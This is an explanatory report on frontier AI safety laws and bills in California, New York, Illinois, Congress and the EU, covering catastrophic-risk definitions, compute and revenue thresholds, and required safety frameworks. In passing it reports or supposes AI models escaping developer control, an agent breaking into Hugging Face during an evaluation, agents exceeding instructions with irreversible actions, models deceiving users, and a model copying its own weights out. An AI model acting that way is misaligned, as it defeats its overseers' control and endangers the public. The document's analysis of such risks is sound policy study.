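# Regulating AI companies against catastrophic and existential risk: the obligations proposed and what they would require

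## The risks, the companies and the laws in play

The laws and bills described here would make the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models legally responsible for managing the risk that those models cause mass death, enormous damage or a loss of human control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has put comparable duties into its AI Act. Several bills are pending in the US Congress, but none has passed. The laws and bills usually require developers to write and publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents to government. Illinois also requires them to pay for an outside audit.

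Most of the rules concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold. The duties fall mainly on *developers*, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Deployers* are companies that use the models in their own work or services, such as a hospital that answers patients through a chatbot.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

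An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes a world in which people survive but can never take power back from AI systems. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN, a Florida public broadcaster, reports these statements in its guide to the pending bills, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

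Legislators have set the threshold for catastrophic harm far below extinction. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a large harm in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must come about in one of three listed ways. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, has the full wording. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps both figures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the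 casualty thresholds in current US bills between 50 and 100 deaths.

The smaller harm stands in for the larger one. An engineered pandemic that killed everybody would first kill 51 people, so a company that guards against the statutory harm also guards, to some extent, against extinction by the same route. Officials and courts can also assess 51 deaths or a billion dollars in damage with the ordinary tools of safety law. But a model that might kill 60 people and a model that might end humanity both fall under "catastrophic risk", and SB 53 leaves companies to decide whether to sort risks into tiers. The harm must also come from a single incident, which fits an epidemic or an attack on a power grid better than a gradual handover of power to AI systems, in which no one event might meet the threshold.

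European law uses a broader concept, *systemic risk*, which CSIS says includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

A few members of Congress want to legislate on existential risk directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence by capabilities, such as the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

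### Three routes to harm

A large harm counts as catastrophic under the US texts only if a model brings it about by one of three routes.

- **Weapons.** The model helps someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act added cyber weapons and replaced the test of expertise with a test of whether the assistance is publicly available.
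- **Crimes and cyberattacks without oversight.** The model itself carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, while no human exercises meaningful oversight.
- **Evading control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or its user. Escape alone is not enough, since it must also threaten the deaths or damage in the definition.

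The differences in wording affect which cases are covered. Suppose a criminal has a model write malware and then launches the attack personally. Under the federal bill, the model has helped make a cyber weapon. In California, the case fits neither the first route, which omits cyber weapons, nor the second, because a human directed the attack.

Both texts also exclude risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

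In mid-2025, a working group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reviewed the evidence that models can do these things. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), relied on an international scientific assessment by 96 experts, which sorted the harms of AI by the strength of the evidence. The evidence was clear and established for scams, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. The statutory routes therefore mainly involve the harms with weaker evidence. Experts' estimates of when those harms might arrive ranged from within months to decades away.

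The growth came partly from the companies' own tests. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Such a result shows knowledge, but it does not show that an amateur with the model could make a pathogen in a laboratory.

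The evidence on hacking has since changed considerably. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

### Why the duties fall on companies

The first reason is that developers have information outsiders lack. A developer tests a model before anyone outside sees it, and knows how it has secured and used the model internally. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Current and former OpenAI staff had made a similar complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", writing that AI companies have financial incentives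 to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis of an earlier bill.

Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. They say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison supports outside checks on what companies report, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

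A second argument is that a new model's developer receives the revenue, while the victims of an epidemic or a failed power grid would mostly be people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call harm to such third parties an externality, and a company that does not bear it will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for safety's sake may lose customers to one that does not. A duty that binds all developers removes some of that disadvantage.

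The law usually makes whoever harms others pay for the damage, but this may not work for catastrophes. California's threshold for a catastrophic property loss is $1 billion, twice the annual revenue at which a developer enters the state's stricter tier. A pandemic could produce claims larger than any company's assets, and an extinction would leave no one to make a claim. Since a company can lose no more than it owns, the threat of damages gives it little reason to guard against the part of a disaster that exceeds its assets. Rules that apply before the harm are meant to fill that gap.

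### The case against

Opponents reply that existing law already covers much of this. Hacking, extortion and murder are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and people injured by a careless company can sue it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves think existing regulators could handle some of the risks that incident reports reveal without new AI-specific powers, and they mention insurance as a way to make companies bear more of the cost of harm. Congress could also fill gaps in liability law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently regards lawsuits and advance duties as compatible.

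Another objection is that government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves, because a general-purpose model has many applications, most of them harmless, and the danger depends on the application. Colorado took this approach with a law on algorithmic decision-making, which places a duty of care on developers and deployers. A related idea is *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older tools already pose. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information partly reflects this idea.

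Regulating how AI is used suits cases such as automated hiring, where a deployer chooses the setting and can change it. It helps less when the harm begins inside the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released and no customer had used.

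The remaining objection is the cost of regulation to AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", largely to keep American companies ahead of China. Trump wrote in September 2026 that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The technology trade group CCIA has also asked for rules in proportion to risk, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Yet after Mythos, the administration itself considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, before settling on a voluntary scheme in June 2026.

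Much of the disagreement is about timing. The international assessment behind the California report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. Bommasani and colleagues answer that predictions can be sound before any harm is observed, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The analogy overstates the case for regulation, because the physics of a bomb is far better understood than the behaviour of future AI models. Still, it supports modest duties that produce evidence, such as publication and incident reporting, better than it supports a ban.

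### How the laws came about

The EU acted first, enacting the AI Act in June 2024 with rules for general-purpose models. It then published a Code of Practice that sets out how developers can comply. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement by the European Commission starts in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the Act another way.

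In California, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the legislature in 2024. It placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and required a means of shutting models down. Industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened the working group whose report appeared in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes what happened between the veto and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which was lighter and centred on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

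New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. He did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Some of the Illinois duties start a year after the rest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

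In Congress, Trahan and the Republican Representative Jay Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. As a single bill, it might have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they therefore split it up and that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) the same day.

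The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Trahan is rewriting the bill, partly to let stricter state laws survive. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released new text by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Bills that don't pass before the present Congress ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced.

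| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Date in force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law since 2024 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act | In use since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None |
| California SB 53 | Law; signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
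| New York RAISE Act | Law; signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee since 23 July 2026; rewrite under way | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee since 23 July 2026 | None |
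| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 | None |

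## Which companies and models the duties cover

The frontier laws cover companies that train very large models. How many duties a company has depends on its revenue and, under the federal bill, also on its spending on AI. Companies that only use AI models have almost no duties under these laws.

### Computing power

Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of how capable it will be. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). New York uses the same figure, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of it, 10^25. At least 30 models had passed the EU threshold by June 2025, but probably only a handful had passed the American one, according to counts by the research group Epoch AI cited in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026).

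The duties can start before training ends. SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill. FRONTIER also covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and does not mention intentions. A company could therefore argue that it stays outside the bill until the computing power used so far passes 10^26.

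The federal total includes the original training run and any later *fine-tuning* (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, these later stages once used about 1% of a model's training compute, and industry observers now put the share at 10 to 20%.

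Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. FRONTIER's definition does not settle whether the repeated work or the work of producing data counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another state's law with the same threshold does not.

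### Revenue and spending

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 also used $500 million a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

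FRONTIER replaced that figure with two tests, one of revenue and one of "AI-related development expenditures". The second counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Both tests cover the 36 months before the first day of each month.

| FRONTIER tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report for each new model it deploys; reports of critical safety incidents |
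| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration and reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A company that grows into the large tier has at least 90 days to publish its framework.

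The federal revenue test of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, so it is much easier to meet than California's. But a developer enters the tier only if it meets both tests. A laboratory funded by investors, with almost no revenue, stays in the lowest tier even if it has spent $20 billion. If it also does not deploy its models, it never has to publish a transparency report, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. Such a laboratory would also stay out of California's upper tier.

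The revenue test presumably exists to spare small companies. Congress could drop it from the large tier with little effect on start-ups, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small.

Both texts also count the money of a company's *affiliates*, meaning companies under the same control, so that a group cannot escape the duties by splitting itself up. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts control held "directly or indirectly". FRONTIER's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, so the parent could argue that its revenue does not count. This looks like a drafting mistake that a few words would fix.

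### Four invented companies

The following companies are imaginary. The money figures are totals for the past 36 months.

| Company | Training and finances | SB 53 | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young laboratory | Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations; $80 million in revenue, $1.5 billion in AI spending | Frontier developer | Large |
| Giant | Trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations; $300 billion in revenue, $90 billion in AI spending | Large | Very large |
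| Fine-tuner | Added 10^23 operations to another company's model of 3 × 10^26; $40 million in revenue | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Bank | Trained nothing; runs an AI agent it bought; $60 billion in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |

The young laboratory's duties depend heavily on which test a law uses. California requires it to publish a basic report on its model and to report incidents, but not to have a safety framework. FRONTIER would require it to write and follow one and to pay for a yearly audit. If its revenue were $40 million instead of $80 million, it would drop to the lowest federal tier, even with the same model and spending. The EU's threshold covers both the laboratory's model and the giant's if the companies offer them in the EU.

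The bank is much bigger than the laboratory, but its size is irrelevant because the revenue tests apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

### Fine-tuners and open-weight developers

The fine-tuner in the example added about one three-thousandth of the original computing power. SB 53 does not cover the fine-tuner, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

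FRONTIER is less clear because its total for a model includes both the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", without specifying that one company must have done both. On a broad reading, the fine-tuner has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report, which would bring in a very large number of small firms. The sponsors do not seem to want this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin describing the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier.

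Many fine-tuners start from an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone can download and alter it. The definitions in SB 53 and FRONTIER make no exception for open-weight developers, and both treat making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. FRONTIER also lists releasing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that already offers a model through its website may owe a second transparency report when it publishes the weights.

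Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies or stop others from removing the safeguards through further training. The shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047 led to a dispute about its effect on open-source development, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) recount in *The State of State AI Law*. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Since it also leaves out most fine-tuners, it addresses the risk from altered copies mainly through the original developer's risk assessment before release. Only large developers have to publish a summary of that assessment.

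### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for what they call *entity-based regulation*, in which the law covers companies that spend heavily on advanced AI research, whichever models they train. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The young laboratory in the example would be covered only if it spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion of its $1.5 billion in a single calendar year.

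A major objection to compute thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts capability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding, and it improved further when it had more time to think. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used for this thinking, because it is used after training. The smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models at these tasks, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

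Another problem is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to guard a powerful training method, which a foreign government then steals. It might hire a saboteur. It might own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Rules that consider each model separately could overlook the danger of combining the two.

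Rules for individual models also need to define when a model counts as new, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. FRONTIER leaves the criteria for a "substantial modification" to officials, who would have 180 days to write them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report regularly on dangerous capabilities they have found in any of their systems, with extra reports before major decisions.

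The paper also considers using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. It mostly rejects the idea, because companies would have a reason not to look for such capabilities if finding them meant being regulated.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the whole institution. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after it leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. The bank comparison works best for models that a company runs on its own servers and keeps updating. An open-weight model is closer to the drug, because the developer has little control over it after release.

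SB 53 and FRONTIER cover a company once one of its models passes a compute threshold, but many of the duties then apply to the company as a whole, including its security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. It still has the weakness of the compute test, since a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is exempt however much it spends.

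One objection to entity-based rules is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models. If a company with a modest budget could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would not cover it. They reply that the leading companies would still pose special risks and need supervision, but admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A compute threshold has the same problem, because cheap models usually take less compute to train.

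Congress could cover more of these cases by applying the duties to any company with either a very large training run or a very large budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this kind of trigger. FRONTIER requires a company to meet the training-run test first and then the budget test, which keeps the number of covered companies small.

### How thresholds age

As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations. Sexton cites a projection that 239 models will exceed that level by 2030. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that SB 53 could therefore come to cover many more developers. Training at 10^26 operations may be routine by 2030, and regulators with few technical staff would then be dividing their attention among models far from the frontier.

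As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model as dangerous as today's largest could eventually fall below the threshold. Officials can raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but they would have to lower it or add another test to keep up with more efficient training.

FRONTIER as introduced would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only a new act of Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted.

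The one-way rule, which stops the Under Secretary from lowering the thresholds, conflicts with the bill's other instructions. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. The rule reassures smaller developers that an official cannot extend the act to them without a vote in Congress. But if a small, efficient model turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the act. Trahan is rewriting the bill, but the changes that Lau and colleagues list do not include a power to lower the thresholds.

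A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adopt a different threshold based on development cost, test performance or company size, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. The legislature removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them.

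The EU gives its officials the most discretion. Sexton writes that the Commission can adjust the threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Officials can therefore regulate one small, dangerous model without regulating every model of its size, but developers cannot tell from the number of operations alone whether the stricter rules will apply.

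### Deployers

The American frontier proposals would require very little of deployers. Saxena reports that under FRONTIER, companies that only use AI tools built by others would face the lightest requirements. But the bill as introduced seems to leave them out entirely. Its lowest tier starts with companies that have trained a frontier model, and the sponsors' summary lists no duty for a company that only uses one. The bank in the example would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a system for reporting incidents to the Under Secretary.

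Other laws still apply to the bank. FRONTIER would stop states from placing certain kinds of new catastrophic-risk duties on developers but leave state rules on the use and deployment of AI in force. The June discussion draft made a similar distinction and would also have doubled the fines for bank fraud and money laundering committed with AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

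The bank could also be liable for negligence if its agent caused harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a deployer cannot excuse itself by pleading that the agent was unpredictable. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and there are already published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Directors must also inform themselves about their company's affairs, including staff's use of unapproved AI agents.

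It is an open question whether deployers should face *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies might avoid AI agents altogether if they had no practical way to manage or insure against that liability. They propose a register that would link every agent to a legally responsible person and allow the agent's authority to be revoked.

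Most catastrophic-risk duties apply only to developers, for good reasons. A bank that uses a model has little chance of discovering that the model learned to deceive people during training, and the bank may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers could appear during training, before there are any users. Regulating uses instead would also require legislators to foresee which of a model's many possible uses are dangerous.

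Duties on deployers also reach far more businesses. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, banking and other services. It defined the decisions it covered so broadly that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media. The bill was about discrimination, so it is only a rough guide to how much catastrophic-risk duties would burden deployers.

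Still, deployers control some things that developers do not. The bank decides which accounts its agent can reach and whether an employee approves each payment. The causes of catastrophe listed in the statutes include a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Outside the developer's own premises, the deployer largely decides how much oversight there is. Sexton points out that rules for models do not cover agentic systems, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act. Some of these systems run on non-frontier models, and then neither the developer nor the deployer has duties under the frontier laws.

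A narrow duty might fill part of this gap. It could require only companies that let AI agents operate power grids, payment networks or similar systems to limit the agents' access and keep a way to stop them. Most businesses would be unaffected. Neither SB 53 nor FRONTIER contains such a duty.

### Developers that use their own models

A developer that uses its own model to write code or run experiments is also the model's deployer. It knows how the model was trained and chooses the model's tools, permissions and supervision, so the usual reasons for exempting deployers do not apply. Internal use can also be riskier than a public release, because a company may try out its most capable model before finishing the safeguards.

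SB 53 and FRONTIER both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under FRONTIER, giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report.

Separate duties cover internal use. In California, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight. FRONTIER's framework must cover any decision to use a model internally, even on a small scale. The independent verification organization must also assess internal use by very large developers. Large developers must also send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

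A developer below the large tier has none of these duties. Under FRONTIER, the young laboratory in the example would have to cover internal use in its framework and send the summaries, but it would not need the outside assessment. In California it has none of these duties because its revenue is too low. Under either text, it would have to report a critical safety incident that its model caused during internal use.

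## The written safety framework a company must publish and follow

A large developer's main duty is to have a *safety framework*, a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one on its website (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER bill use the same words. Companies could usually depart from their earlier, voluntary frameworks without legal consequences. SB 53 makes the commitments in a company's framework legally binding, and each violation can cost the company up to $1 million, as Kodama and Chen explain.

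### What a framework must cover

The three state laws list the same ten subjects, and FRONTIER lists nine. Most of them follow a model from testing to release.

The company first chooses its own *capability thresholds*. Each describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The state laws allow several tiers of thresholds. The company must then explain how it tests each model against them. None of the four American texts specifies a test.

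The next part of the framework covers safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers or limits on who may use the model. FRONTIER has no separate item for applying safeguards. This looks like an oversight, because a later item requires the company to review "such mitigation" before it releases a model. The bill also defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a framework with no safeguards would probably not qualify.

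The company must also describe how it reviews the test results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The laws require the review but leave the decision to the company. A company could write in its framework that the chief executive will consider the results, without naming any result that would stop a release.

The framework also covers how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters. The remaining subjects include industry standards, outside evaluators, the response to critical safety incidents and internal governance.

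A company may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. FRONTIER would also require it to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

All four American texts require the company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework, the state laws give it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Levi and colleagues confirm that the enacted Illinois law has both rules. The FRONTIER bill would also require the company to publish the new version and a justification, but it sets a 30-day deadline only for the justification and no separate deadline for the framework.

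The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice goes further on testing and security than the American texts do. Kodama and Chen write that a company's evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. The company must also define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it will keep away from its models, including at least insiders and outside attackers other than states. The Code counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat.

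| Text | Framework duty starts | Thresholds and tests | Outside evaluators | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Company describes how it "approaches" them | Company describes its approach to using them | Company describes its practices |
| RAISE | 1 January 2027 | Company describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As SB 53, but in detail | As SB 53, but in detail |
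| SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| FRONTIER, section 4(a) | One year after enactment | Company explains how it "carries out" the work; officials set minimum requirements | Company explains how it uses them | Company explains its practices |
| EU Code, safety chapter | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluators need adequate access, time and resources | Required for each new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" | Company must defend at least against non-state outsiders and insiders |

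The state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. A company can probably write one framework for all three states. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would then determine how detailed the framework has to be, because it is the only one of the three laws that requires detail. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether they can reuse their existing governance documents.

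### An invented threshold, from test to release

A company's framework might have a threshold for biological weapons. A model would cross it if people with no laboratory training completed at least twice as many steps of a difficult procedure with the model as with only a search engine. This comparison fits the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can find elsewhere.

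The company recruits 60 volunteers and gives them a harmless microbe in place of a pathogen. Thirty use a search engine and complete 30% of the steps on average. The other thirty use the model with its filters switched off and complete 48%. The ratio is 1.6, below the threshold of 2. But the sample is small, and the company's statisticians calculate that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3. Under the framework, the company must treat the threshold as crossed if the top of this range reaches 2, which it does here.

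The company therefore has to add safeguards. It builds a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens and pays testers to try to get around it. Without the filter, the testers obtain dangerous instructions in 310 of 500 attempts. With the filter, they succeed in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The framework allows release if the success rate is below 1%.

The company may now offer the model on its own servers, where the filter works. Under its framework, it may not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filter. For the same reason, only a small safety team within the company may use the unfiltered version, and the weights need strong protection against theft.

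Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.4% chance of working, someone who tried 200 times would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A careful framework would therefore also specify how soon the company suspends the account of anyone who keeps trying.

Now suppose the company had written one sentence differently, so that a model crosses the threshold only when the *measured* ratio reaches 2. The same model, with the same test results, has a measured ratio of 1.6, so the company would need no filter and could publish the weights. The framework would still cover every subject on California's list, and the company would have followed it exactly.

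### Companies write the rules that bind them

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it require a company to describe its approach to catastrophic risk and to follow that description. Their main weakness is that they set no minimum standard for the approach.

Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks can favour the less careful company. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for six weeks and another promises "appropriate testing". If both test a model for four weeks, only the first has broken the law, so company lawyers will prefer vague promises.

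California's legislators considered an earlier, more demanding version of SB 53 that would have required a protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The final act dropped that phrase. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill's approach "light-touch" in its analysis of an earlier draft. The legislature also acknowledged in the act's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care (AGORA's copy of the act).

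A framework that skipped one of the ten subjects would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the published frameworks, and a conspicuously weak one may embarrass the company that wrote it.

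One argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks is that methods for testing frontier models change quickly, so a test that legislators fixed in 2025 might be useless by now. Another is that developers know their own models best. These are good reasons to let a company choose its methods, but not to let it choose how much risk the public has to accept.

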